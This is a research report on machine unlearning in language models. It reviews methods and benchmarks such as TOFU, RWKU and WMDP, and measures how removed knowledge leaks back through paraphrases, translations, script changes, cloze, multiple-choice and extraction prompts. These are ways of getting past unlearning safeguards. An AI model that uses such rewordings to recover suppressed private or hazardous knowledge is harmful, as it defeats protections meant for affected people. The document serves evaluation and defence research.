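# Leakage of unlearned knowledge under paraphrased, reformatted and multiple-choice queries

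## What is unlearning, and in how many forms can one fact be asked for?

Machine unlearning means modifying a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen part of its training data, while keeping its other abilities. For large language models, that part is usually a body of facts, such as details about a private person, the contents of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but for a large model this costs far too much to repeat for every unlearning request. Unlearning methods instead train the existing model a little further on a small set of examples, with an objective that makes the unwanted answers less likely.

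Those examples usually present each fact in only one way, for instance as a question followed by its answer. But users can reword the question, leave a gap in a sentence for the model to fill, or offer four answers to choose from, and unlearned models commonly still give the fact in reply to some of these requests. A query form is the combination of wording and task format used to ask for a fact. Leakage means that an unlearned model gives an answer that unlearning should have removed, or assigns that answer a high probability.

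### Forget set, retain set and retain-only model

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the task formally. A developer has trained a model on a dataset of prompts and answers. The forget set is the subset whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is everything else. The goal is a model that behaves like one trained only on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues call that reference model the retrained model, while others call it a retain model or an oracle. This report uses "retain-only model" for all of these.

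In practice, the two sets are defined more loosely. A model's knowledge of a famous person may come from thousands of web pages, and nobody can find them all. Researchers then use "forget set" for whatever texts about the chosen facts the method trains on, and "retain set" for a sample of the knowledge that the model should keep. The utility side of the task is to preserve that knowledge, along with general ability and fluent text, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would leak nothing but be useless.

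The retain-only model matters because a model that never learned a fact rarely scores zero when tested on it. It can still guess a plausible birth year, and it will pick the right letter in a four-option question about a quarter of the time. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested the language model Llama-2-7B on questions about invented authors and scored its replies by ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a reply reproduces in order. The model scored 0.36 before any training on these authors and 0.98 after. Since it could not have known about them before training, the 0.36 probably comes from the full-sentence answers, which repeat the author's name and other words of the question. Requiring an unlearned model to score zero would therefore mean requiring it to do worse than a model that never knew the facts.

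### What the methods push up and down

Most unlearning methods minimise a forget loss plus a constant times a retain loss (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Simplicity Prevails*). The retain loss is typically the ordinary training loss, and minimising it raises the probability of the right answers on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary training step, so it raises the prediction loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. This makes the set's tokens (the words and word pieces that a model reads and writes) less likely. The plain version has no retain loss. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the step for an example does not shrink once the model has unlearned it, so the parameters keep moving at a steady rate. In their experiments, the language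 model soon produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

Gradient difference adds the retain loss to gradient ascent, so it lowers the probability of the forget answers while ordinary training maintains that of the retained ones. Maini and colleagues draw one retained example at random for every forget example, which keeps the compute needed for unlearning proportional to the size of the forget set.

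Negative preference optimisation (NPO) comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique that trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the preferred answer and lowering the rejected one relative to a frozen copy of the model. NPO keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget answers there. If p is the current probability of a forget answer, p_ref its probability under the frozen copy and β a positive constant, the loss for that answer is

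(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β). At the start p equals p_ref and the weight is 1. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its old probability has a weight of about 0.18, so the push weakens as forgetting proceeds. As β approaches zero the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

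Fan and colleagues propose SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the frozen copy. It lowers the average log-probability per token of the forget answer, whatever that probability was before unlearning. They argue that distance from the frozen copy is a poor guide to how much forgetting an example still needs, so NPO can keep lowering the probability of an answer that the model barely knew and do too little to one that it had memorised well.

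Refusal tuning raises the probability of a refusal. It replaces the answers to forget-set questions with sentences such as "I do not know the answer" and trains on the new pairs in the ordinary way. The correct answer becomes less likely only because the refusal becomes more likely. Maini and colleagues use a hundred wordings of the refusal and add a retain loss. They call the method preference optimisation, although it does not use the DPO objective, which they tried and found unstable.

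For each question about the chosen facts, DPO with refusals makes the refusal (the preferred answer) more likely and the original correct answer (the rejected one) less likely. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also tests a method called DPO, but it uses invented descriptions of the person as the preferred text, so the model learns to make things up rather than to decline.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) computes its loss from hidden activations, the vectors of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, rather than from output probabilities. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) fix one random direction and train the model so that, at a chosen layer, its activations on every token of the forget text move towards a large vector in that direction. This is meant to keep later layers from extracting usable information from the text. On the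 retain text, they penalise any departure from the original activations. The forget text is biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the retain text is Wikipedia prose.

These losses are applied to different kinds of text. Maini and colleagues apply gradient ascent to question-and-answer pairs. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) applies gradient ascent and NPO to running prose about a person, but keeps the question-and-answer format for refusal tuning and DPO, where the model needs a question to refuse. In each case the loss is a sum over particular strings of tokens rather than a function of the fact itself, so only an experiment can show whether its effect carries over to another string with the same meaning.

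### One fact in five forms

Ye and colleagues use the novelist Stephen King's birth year, 1947, to illustrate the problem. The table shows five query forms for this fact.

| Query form | What the user enters | What the model must output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | When was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Paraphrase | What is Stephen King's year of birth? | 1947 |
| Cloze | Stephen King was born in the year ____. | 1947 |
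| Multiple choice | In which year was Stephen King born? A. 1947 B. 1951 C. 1943 D. 1939 | A |
| Spelled out | When was Stephen King born? Write the answer one character at a time. | 1, 9, 4, 7, each as its own token |

A paraphrase is a reworded question with the same meaning and the same correct answer. A cloze is a sentence with a gap where the answer belongs. Both require the model to produce the same tokens as the direct question does, and only the text before them changes. If unlearning has made "1947" unlikely wherever Stephen King is mentioned, accuracy should fall on all three forms. If it has trained the model to refuse questions of a certain form, the model may still complete the cloze correctly, since a cloze contains no question.

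Multiple choice also changes the output. The model has to find the year among the options and then produce its label. A forget set of biographical prose or ordinary questions doesn't train the model on that label as an answer, and it couldn't sensibly do so, because the correct letter depends on the order of the options.

Spelling out an answer keeps its content but changes its tokens. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may treat a common word as a single token, but the same word written character by character reaches the model as a sequence of different tokens with different internal vectors. Ye and colleagues treat "1947" as one token. Some tokenisers split a four-digit number into two tokens, but "1 9 4 7" is a different sequence on any of them. For an answer in words, such as "author", the model would have to spell the word letter by letter.

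Researchers score the same form of query in different ways. Jin and colleagues take sentences from a person's Wikipedia page, blank out a piece of knowledge and ask the model to fill it in. *RepSelect* (2026) uses the same sentences but shows the model only the text before the blank and scores the continuation, a format closer to the passages in its forget set. Scoring varies even more for multiple choice. Li and colleagues show the model four options and take the highest-scoring letter among A, B, C and D as its answer. For questions on real authors and world facts, Maini and colleagues compute the probability of each candidate answer's full text, then divide the correct answer's probability by the total for all candidates. This calculation needs no letter labels, so it tests the answer's own words.

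Five forms are a small sample of the possible ones. Jin and colleagues also ask questions in French, German and Spanish, and reverse the question so that the user describes the person and the model must name them. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) sort rewordings into 25 elementary types, such as a change of modal verb, and build questions in 174 combinations of language and script. Form coverage is the number and variety of query forms in which a forget set presents each fact, and it is lowest when the set has only one question per fact.

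### Three test beds

TOFU, the dataset of Maini and colleagues, contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. The language model GPT-4 wrote their biographies from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Researchers fine-tune a model on the dataset, then try to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, so the largest forget set holds 20 authors and 400 pairs. Because the facts enter the model only during fine-tuning, researchers can make a retain-only model with little compute by fine-tuning a second copy on the remaining authors. *ICCU* (2026) still uses TOFU, together with WMDP.

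RWKU, by Jin and colleagues, tests the removal of knowledge about 200 real, very famous people, including Stephen King. It has 13,131 test questions on the people to forget: 3,268 cloze sentences, 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 adversarial variants, including multiple-choice questions. RWKU includes only questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model could answer, so at least that model is known to have the knowledge before unlearning. RWKU supplies no forget set. In its main experiments, the model itself first writes descriptions of the person, and the unlearning method then trains on them.

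WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. They cover knowledge adjacent to the most dangerous material, so that the dataset does not itself serve as a manual. Li and colleagues train with their unlearning method, RMU, only on papers and code documents, not on the questions. RMU lowered the biology score of one model, Zephyr-7B, from 63.7 per cent to 31.2, where blind guessing would give 25.

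Training a retain-only model is impractical for RWKU and WMDP because it would require a full pre-training run on a corpus without any information about Stephen King, for example, or any virology that could be used for weapons. Studies on these datasets generally compare the unlearned model with the original model or with the score expected from random guessing.

### Residual access

Where a retain-only model does exist, it allows one scale for all query forms. Skow and colleagues define residual access as

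R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

where p_U is the probability that the unlearned model assigns to the correct answer, p_O that of the retain-only model (the O stands for oracle), and p_FT that of the trained model before unlearning (FT for fine-tuned). To obtain each p, one feeds the model the question and then the correct answer token by token, notes the probability of every token in turn, and corrects for length. Maini and colleagues make the correction by taking the n-th root of the product for an answer of n tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a product of 0.504 and a length-corrected probability of about 0.80. An average over all the facts under test then goes into the formula.

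Suppose the trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85, the retain-only model 0.05 and the unlearned model 0.25. Then R = (0.25 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so a quarter of the probability that training added remains. An R of 0 would mean that the unlearned model gives the correct answer the same probability as a model that never saw the facts, and an R of 1 would mean that unlearning had not lowered the probability at all.

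The same 0.25 may not indicate leakage when the question takes another form. On a four-option question, the retain-only model may also put 0.25 on the correct letter by guessing. With p_O = 0.25 and the trained model again at 0.85, R is zero, so there is no leakage.

R falls below zero when unlearning makes the correct answer less likely than it would be for an ignorant model. Skow and colleagues observed this with gradient difference, which removed on average 110.5 per cent of the gap (an R of about −0.1) on questions asked and answered in languages other than the one used for unlearning. Such overshooting may come from general damage to the model, so a lower R is not always better. R is also unstable when the trained model is barely more likely than the ignorant one to give the correct answer in a given form. If p_FT is 0.07 and p_O is 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the unlearned model's probability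 changes R by 0.5.

Measuring the probability of the correct answer can reveal knowledge that the model's replies don't show. A model normally outputs its most likely continuation, so a refusal or a wrong year can become the top answer while the correct year keeps nearly all of its former probability. Maini and colleagues call this an illusion of forgetting. A test that checked only the reply would count the fact as forgotten, though a differently worded request might still retrieve it.

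To compare methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stop each one at the same level of forgetting on the material it trains on. They use the first checkpoint where unlearning has closed at least 95 per cent of the gap between the trained and the retain-only model, averaged across the languages of the forget set, and at least 90 per cent in each language. This guarantees an average R of 0.05 or less on the trained material, so a much higher R in another form is leakage that unlearning on the training examples did not remove.

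## Do unlearned models still answer reworded questions?

Many unlearned models still answer reworded questions, but they often answer the original questions about equally well. A correct answer to a paraphrase may mean that unlearning suppressed the answer only for the trained wording, or that it barely suppressed the answer at all. Telling these cases apart requires the unlearned model's scores on the original questions, along with scores from a model trained only on the retained data and from the model before unlearning. Published tests often leave out one of these.

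### Methods that forget neither wording

In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025) argue that unlearning typically makes a model forget only the exact expressions in the forget set. Their benchmark, UGBench, compares 13 unlearning methods on Phi-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The questions come from TOFU, a small set about the Harry Potter books, and ZsRE, which researchers normally use to test fact editing. TOFU includes one rewording of each forget question, which gives 40, 200 or 400 test items depending on the split. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings for the 50 Harry Potter forget questions.

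The thirteen methods include gradient ascent, NPO and refusal tuning, which the benchmark labels DPO. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Who's Harry Potter uses the same kind of copy but subtracts its next-token predictions instead of its weights. Unlearning from logit difference (ULD) trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and forget everything else, then subtracts the assistant's scores from the original model's. An instruction-only method leaves the weights unchanged and tells the model to answer as if it had never known about the subject. The other six methods are variants with added retain losses.

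The table gives the length-corrected probability, in per cent, that Llama-2-7B assigns to the correct answers to the 200 questions in TOFU's 5 per cent split. PERMU is the method that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Model or method | Original question | Rephrased question |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Instruction only | 90.2 | 64.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
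| Refusal tuning | 92.2 | 69.3 |
| Task vectors | 78.7 | 59.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 80.7 | 53.4 |
| ULD | 97.8 | 64.0 |
| PERMU | 39.2 | 30.1 |

After gradient ascent, the model still assigns the answer a probability of 83 per cent on the questions used for unlearning and 60 per cent on rephrased versions. A model that never saw these authors assigns 12 per cent on the rephrased questions. The 60 per cent does not by itself show that forgetting failed to generalise, because the model had forgotten little even on the original questions. All the methods assign the answer a lower probability after the rephrased question than after the original.

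The comparison has no row for the model before unlearning. The nearest substitute is the instruction-only row, which uses the original model's weights. Using its values for p_FT in the formula for residual access gives gradient ascent an R of 0.91 on the original questions and 0.92 on the rephrased ones. The corresponding values are 0.92 and 0.95 for NPO, and 0.33 and 0.34 for PERMU. The true R values should be lower, because the instruction probably lowers the probabilities somewhat. Still, R is so similar for the original and rephrased questions that rewording seems to explain very little of the leakage on this split.

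Scores based on the models' replies suggest that rewording a question even hides some of the remaining knowledge. After gradient ascent, ROUGE-L recall is 73.2 per cent on the original questions and 46.0 per cent on the reworded ones, compared with 39.6 and 35.8 per cent for the retain-only model. The excess over the retain-only model shrinks from 34 points to 10. Part of that drop may be an artefact, since a reworded question tends to produce a reworded reply, and ROUGE counts only words that match the reference answer.

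The forgetting was weak partly because Wang and colleagues adjusted each method's learning rate to keep utility similar across methods, which let the amount of forgetting vary. On the smallest TOFU split, with 40 questions, plain gradient ascent and NPO forgot much more. They scored 29 and 31 per cent on the rephrased questions, compared with 15 per cent for the retain-only model and 69 per cent for the instruction-only method. Adding an ordinary retain loss raised gradient ascent to 63 per cent but left NPO at 31 per cent. PERMU scored 15 per cent, the same as the retain-only model.

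Forgetting was again weak on both wordings of the Harry Potter questions. On Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent left a probability of 68.7 per cent on the original questions and 66.1 on the rewordings, and NPO left 65.1 and 63.1. The retain-only model gave about 19.5 on either. ROUGE recall after gradient ascent was above 93 per cent for both wordings, so the model still gave nearly all the answers. The instruction had almost no effect on this dataset (99.7 per cent on the original questions, 94.8 on the rewordings), which makes it a better stand-in for the untouched model than it was on TOFU. With that stand-in, gradient ascent has an R of 0.61 on the original questions and 0.62 on the rewordings.

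If forgetting extends beyond the trained wording, stronger unlearning should lower scores on original and rephrased questions together. PERMU can test this because one number, C, controls its strength. The method runs the model on a forget question twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the input vectors of the words that name the subject. It then trains the model towards the noisy prediction minus C times the normal one. Wang and colleagues varied C on Phi-1.3B with the 40-question split. At C = 0, the correct answer scored 36.5 per cent after original questions and 29.5 after rephrased ones. The scores fell to 27.1 and 22.8 at C = 0.1, 13.7 and 12.2 at 0.2, and 2.8 and 2.7 at 0.3. They were lower after rephrased questions at every setting, though raising C from 0.2 to 0.3 also cut the utility score from 47.7 to 39.7. This test covers only one method and 40 questions, but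 it shows no sign of knowledge that only rephrased questions can recover.

### Reworded answers and renamed subjects

Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearned models still recall paraphrases of the correct answer. They measured the probability that models gave these paraphrases on the 40-question split. With the original questions, it was 17.5 per cent after refusal tuning, 13.5 after task vectors, 11.5 after Who's Harry Potter and 9.9 after ULD. Rephrasing the questions as well raised these values by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points.

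These numbers are too low to settle the question. The retain-only model already scores 15.5 per cent for the originally worded answer on the rephrased questions of the same split. There is no retain-only score for the paraphrased answers, so we cannot tell how much of the 10 to 17 per cent reflects knowledge. The increases of about one point are also small compared with the spread between methods.

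Individual replies can show a clearer failure of unlearning. One TOFU question asks, "What genre is author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti most known for in his writing?" A model unlearned with ULD incorrectly named travelogues. The same model correctly named French literature when asked, "For which genre of literature is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti best recognized?" The example shows that rewording can bring a fact back, but Wang and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

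A question can also refer to its subject by another name. In the ZsRE part of UGBench, 73 test questions replace the subject with an alias, such as "Charles Philip Arthur George" for "Prince Charles". Gradient ascent left the correct answer at 83.3 per cent on these questions, NPO at 82.7 and PERMU at 79.6, compared with 17.0 for the retain-only model. The instruction-only method did better than all three unlearning methods, at 48.8 per cent, even though it changes no weights. Its instruction names the subject to be forgotten, and the model apparently applies it to the alias too, at least in part. Leakage is large here, although weak forgetting under the original name could again account for much of it.

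### Methods that forget the original answer

Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, include several methods that forget far more of the original answers. They used all 400 questions of TOFU's 10 per cent split and put each one to the models in five ways:

- the original question;
- TOFU's paraphrase of it;
- three indirect prompts, such as "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa", which name the author without asking for the fact;
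- three clue prompts, which present the question as a gap to fill;
- three extraction prompts, one of which asks the model to "reproduce the exact answer".

Each question has 11 prompts, which gives 4,400 replies per model. Exact recovery is the share of replies that contain the correct answer or a known alias. The study also reports ROUGE-L recall. The averages in the table weight the five categories equally. PDU, one of the methods, minimises the forget loss while trying to keep the retain loss under a fixed limit. Cascade, the study's proposed method, suppresses internal activations linked to the forget set and lowers the probability of the answers.

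| Model or method | Exact recovery, average | Exact recovery, extraction prompts | ROUGE, average | ROUGE, extraction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.27% | 17.75% | 0.445 | 0.589 |
| Retain-only model | 0.32% | 0.50% | 0.304 | 0.360 |
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 9.42% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 1.50% | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| PDU | 0.35% | 1.00% | 0.230 | 0.301 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.268 | 0.311 |
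| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.25% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

These averages limit how much the paraphrases alone can have recovered. NPO's average of zero means that none of its 400 paraphrased questions produced an exact answer. RMU's average of 0.62 per cent comes from a total of 3.1 across the five categories. Extraction prompts account for 1.5 of that, so the paraphrases can account for at most 1.6 per cent, or about six of the 400 questions. The same calculation gives at most three questions for PDU. All three methods have average ROUGE scores below the retain-only model's.

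SimNPO is the exception, keeping 78 per cent of the difference in average ROUGE between the model before unlearning and the retain-only model. But in Yu and colleagues' main results for Llama-3.2-3B, SimNPO lowered the average probability of the original answers only from 0.95 to 0.88, while NPO lowered it to 0.23 and RMU to 0.25. The retain-only model gives 0.12. Here too, the method that leaks most under reformulation is the one that barely forgot the trained questions. This link is a little uncertain because Yu and colleagues do not say which model produced the reformulation results. The Llama model is more likely, because NPO left a probability of 0.81 on Qwen3-4B, their other main test model, which would be hard to reconcile with zero exact recoveries.

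Exact recovery is also an insensitive measure, so a score near zero is weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears. Even before unlearning, the model scores only 9.27 per cent on average, although it has learned the answers. TOFU answers are mostly full sentences, and a reply can state the fact without containing the expected string. The mix of prompts lowers the average further. An indirect prompt doesn't ask for the particular fact, so the reply may be about something else even if the model has learned it. One of the clue prompts tells the model to complete a fact but removes the last quarter of the question, as in a request for the name of an author born in Taipei "who ___". A natural completion would fill in the rest of the question without giving the answer.

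Refusals can also lower a model's ROUGE score without showing that it has forgotten the answers. Cascade's average of 0.043 is far below the 0.304 of a model that never saw the authors, mainly because it often replies with sentences such as "I'm not sure I can help with that". To test how much knowledge refusals can hide, Yu and colleagues trained another model simply to refuse the forget questions. Its ROUGE on the original questions was 0.034, yet it still gave the correct answers a probability of 0.79. With Cascade, that probability was 0.16, so refusal alone doesn't explain its result.

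A few replies still reveal knowledge that the direct question did not draw out. The model unlearned with RMU replied that the details were unavailable when asked for the name of a fictitious author born in Seoul. When an extraction prompt asked for the exact answer to the same question, it correctly named Tae-ho Park. Cascade's model also refused at first and then gave the name.

However, the model before unlearning was inconsistent on the same item, giving a wrong name for the direct question and the right one for the extraction prompt. For another author, Rajeev Majumdar, it answered the direct question correctly but named Agatha Christie when asked to reproduce the exact answer. Some wordings work better than others for a given fact, with or without unlearning. A recovered answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but we can't attribute the difference between wordings to unlearning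 without knowing how the original model handled the same prompt.

### Which rewordings leave most access

Skow and colleagues used 25 paraphrase types from an existing linguistic typology. The types fall into seven categories, from changes in word form to changes in how a passage is organised. One type leaves the question unchanged and serves as a control. The language model GPT-5.4 wrote the paraphrases from each TOFU question and its correct answer. Many types don't suit every question, so the 4,000 questions yielded 52,916 paraphrases, about 13 each.

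They rank nine of these types by how well each elicits the correct answer from Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, before and after unlearning with SimNPO. For every question that exists in two types, the type for which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability wins, and a tie counts as half a win. A type's win rate is its average over all competing types and all three models.

| Paraphrase type | Questions | Win rate before | Win rate after | Change |
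|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb | 28 | 77.7% | 67.6% | −10.1 |
| Subordination (moving information between main and subordinate clauses) | 63 | 54.5% | 58.8% | +4.3 |
| Sentence modality (such as a command instead of a question) | 100 | 53.7% | 58.1% | +4.4 |
| Conventional synonym | 91 | 52.1% | 47.4% | −4.7 |
| Synonym that depends on context | 92 | 53.0% | 45.7% | −7.3 |
| Information reorganised across clauses or sentences | 89 | 37.3% | 44.2% | +6.9 |
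| One word replaced by a phrase, or the reverse | 61 | 45.3% | 43.4% | −1.9 |
| Active or passive voice | 26 | 38.8% | 43.0% | +4.2 |
| Word order | 80 | 37.6% | 41.7% | +4.1 |

In all three models, unlearned knowledge remains most accessible when the rewording changes a modal verb, such as asking "Could you name her first book?" instead of "Can you name her first book?" This type of rewording was also the easiest before unlearning, when its lead over the other types was larger.

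A win rate shows how often one type of paraphrase beats the others, but not by how much. A probability of 0.31 beats 0.30 just as 0.90 beats 0.10, so a win rate of 67.6 per cent does not mean that the model leaks 67.6 per cent of the facts. The rates average 50 per cent by construction, both before and after unlearning, so their average would be the same however much SimNPO removed. The comparisons include only paraphrases, so the ranking does not show whether any type leaks more than the trained question. The samples are also small. Modal-verb changes cover 28 questions, and some pairs of types share only 12.

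The changes are more informative than the ranking. The four types that fell all replace individual words and leave the sentence largely as it was, while the five that rose all alter its structure. This pattern would be expected if forgetting spreads most easily to questions that closely resemble the trained ones. But the shifts are modest, and Skow and colleagues give no error margins, so the pattern needs further testing.

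They illustrate the effect of phrasing with an author born in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 12 October 1987. After unlearning, a request that begins "Tell me the full name of the author" gives the correct answer a probability of 0.827. A question that asks "What is the full name" and puts the date before the city gives 0.621. They provide no scores for this pair from before unlearning, so some or all of the 0.206 gap may have existed already. In the ranking, sentence-modality changes were already above word-order changes before SimNPO. The level matters more than the gap, because both values are several times the 0.12 that Yu and colleagues report as the average for a retain-only Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU. Either wording would therefore probably still expose this author's name.

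### The same question in another language or script

Translating a question while keeping the answer in its original language is a more drastic rewording, and Skow and colleagues tested it by comparing unlearned models with a retain-only model. They trained each of the three models on TOFU in 27 languages, one language at a time, then unlearned the facts in the same language and asked about them in the other languages of their benchmark. They stopped each method at a matched level of forgetting, so weak unlearning of the trained questions cannot explain the knowledge that remains.

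On average, unlearned models retain little access to the removed knowledge when questions are translated. For questions in the training language, SimNPO removed 97.2 per cent of the gap between the trained and retain-only models, gradient difference 99.7 per cent and RMU 100.2 per cent. When the questions were translated but the answers were unchanged, the figures were 91.0, 96.4 and 91.1 per cent, leaving residual access of roughly 0.09, 0.04 and 0.09. When the answers also had to be in the other language, removal fell to 81.8 per cent for SimNPO and 63.5 per cent for RMU. For these two methods, changing the answer's tokens exposed much more of the knowledge than changing the question did.

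Of the changes in wording alone, switching script within one language had the largest effect. Skow and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, written in either Devanagari or Roman letters, and kept all the answers in Devanagari. One question was which genre the author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. After unlearning with Romanised questions, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when this question was Romanised, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

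The pattern held over 318 facts and 16 training runs, which covered two model families, two unlearning methods (SimNPO and RMU) and unlearning in either script. The researchers measured how much unlearning increased the negative log-probability of the correct answer. Each additional unit means the probability is divided by about 2.7. When the test script matched the script used for unlearning, the increase was larger by 6.05 units for SimNPO (95 per cent interval 5.83 to 6.27) and 8.26 for RMU (7.66 to 8.80). Because this measure compares each script with its own score before unlearning, it avoids the ambiguity of the Baku pair.

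The Hindi runs all stopped after 100 updates instead of at a matched level of forgetting, so the size of their effects cannot be compared directly with the translation results. They do show that unlearning can nearly erase the answer to a question in one written form and leave it almost untouched in another, even when the words, meaning and required answer are the same.

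## Do they still answer fill-in-the-blank, multiple-choice and spelled-out versions?

Changing the task format often brings back more unlearned knowledge than rewording a question does. In the largest test below, refusal tuning lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58 per cent on direct questions but by only 6 per cent on multiple-choice questions about the same people. The gap depends heavily on the method, the model and the test design, and part of it appears even for facts that nobody tried to remove.

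### TOFU in five other formats

Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, carried out an early test. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on TOFU's question-and-answer pairs, then unlearned the 200 questions of the 5 per cent split in that same form. Afterwards they asked for the facts in five formats that neither the fine-tuning nor the unlearning had used:

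- multiple choice, with wrong options written by the language model GPT-3.5-turbo;
- cloze, with the gap at the end of the answer sentence;
- analogy, where the prompt pairs other authors with facts about them and the model picks the matching fact for a new author;
- odd-one-out, where one statement about a forgotten author stands among statements about retained authors, or the reverse;
- comprehension, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer.

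The comprehension format tests reading rather than memory, because the passage contains the answer. A model that has forgotten an author should still be able to answer correctly, so a low score would point to suppression or general damage.

The study covers gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Joshi and colleagues scored the models every six training steps. The table shows gradient difference at step 24 for Llama-2-7B and step 18 for Phi-1.5, when scores on direct questions had fallen back to about the level of the pretrained model, which was never trained on facts about the authors. All values are out of 100.

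| Test on the forget set | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B, unlearned | Phi-1.5, pretrained | Phi-1.5, fine-tuned | Phi-1.5, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question (ROUGE-L) | 40.3 | 92.6 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 93.0 | 45.0 |
| Cloze (probability) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 | 22.0 | 14.9 |
| Multiple choice, four options (accuracy) | 59.0 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
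| Analogy (accuracy) | 37.0 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 29.5 |
| Odd-one-out (accuracy) | 22.5 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Comprehension question (ROUGE-L) | 41.7 | 56.6 | 51.3 | 42.6 | 48.9 | 44.0 |

The cloze row shows clear leakage. Using the pretrained model as a stand-in for the retain-only model, residual access for Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 respectively is about zero and 0.03 on direct questions, but 0.82 and 0.56 on cloze sentences. Phi-1.5 provides the better evidence, because Llama-2-7B gave the missing words a probability of only 1.8 per cent even before unlearning, so its 0.82 rests on a difference of 1.5 percentage points. The other two methods give similar results on Phi-1.5 at step 18, with residual access of 0.62 (gradient ascent) and 0.60 (KL minimisation) on cloze sentences and below 0.1 on direct questions.

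However, the same split between formats appears for authors the model was meant to remember. Fine-tuning had raised Phi-1.5's ROUGE score and cloze probabilities on these retained authors, and gradient difference erased about three quarters of the ROUGE gain but only about a quarter of the cloze gain. The update seems to have damaged the model's answers to questions in general. The cloze format still recovered the facts the model was meant to forget, so the leakage is real, but the low score on direct questions is not evidence that unlearning precisely targeted those facts, even in that format.

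Part of the gap may also come from comparing ROUGE, which depends only on the reply, with a probability. Some of the printed replies were plainly incoherent. When asked which universities the fictitious author Hina Ameen attended, Llama-2-7B repeated the word "love" dozens of times, yet it correctly completed the fill-in-the-blank version with "the University of Cambridge". For her birthplace, the model correctly named Karachi when asked directly and picked the right letter in multiple choice, but filled in the blank with "the historical city of Lah", apparently the start of Lahore.

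The remaining formats are weak tests of leakage. In multiple choice, fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy by only six points, or 12 questions out of 200, and lowered Phi-1.5's. There was hardly any measurable knowledge to remove, because the pretrained models could already pick most of the right answers from clues in the questions and options. At every stage, odd-one-out scores are close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On analogies, Phi-1.5 did worse after fine-tuning, and the example prompt that Joshi and colleagues print contains the answer.

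Six more steps of gradient difference lowered Llama-2-7B's comprehension scores for both forgotten and retained authors. Its ROUGE on these questions was about 57 for both groups before unlearning, and fell to 17.1 for forgotten authors and 26.3 for retained ones. By then the model often failed to give an answer contained in its prompt, even for authors it was meant to remember.

### The same facts about real people in four forms

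Ye and colleagues ran a larger test with a cleaner comparison between forms. Their benchmark, ORT, uses the 200 famous people of RWKU and has 12,294 test items on the facts to forget. RWKU supplied the direct questions and cloze sentences. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash turned every cloze sentence into a multiple-choice question and every direct question into a request to answer one character at a time, so each new item tests the same fact as an existing one. Another 22,758 items in the same four forms cover facts that the model should keep.

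The researchers removed one person at a time and averaged the results over the first 100 people. They measured the joint probability of the tokens in the correct answer, which for multiple-choice questions is the correct letter. The table gives the relative fall in that probability for Llama-3-8B, in per cent, with the fall on the retain set in brackets.

| Method | Direct question | Cloze | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
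|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 (8.4) | 49.0 (21.0) | 20.0 (8.3) | 14.6 (4.2) |
| NPO | 46.8 (6.4) | 53.4 (21.3) | 19.6 (6.9) | 17.3 (5.3) |
| Refusal tuning | 58.1 (48.1) | 34.0 (29.1) | 5.7 (5.3) | 19.2 (13.9) |
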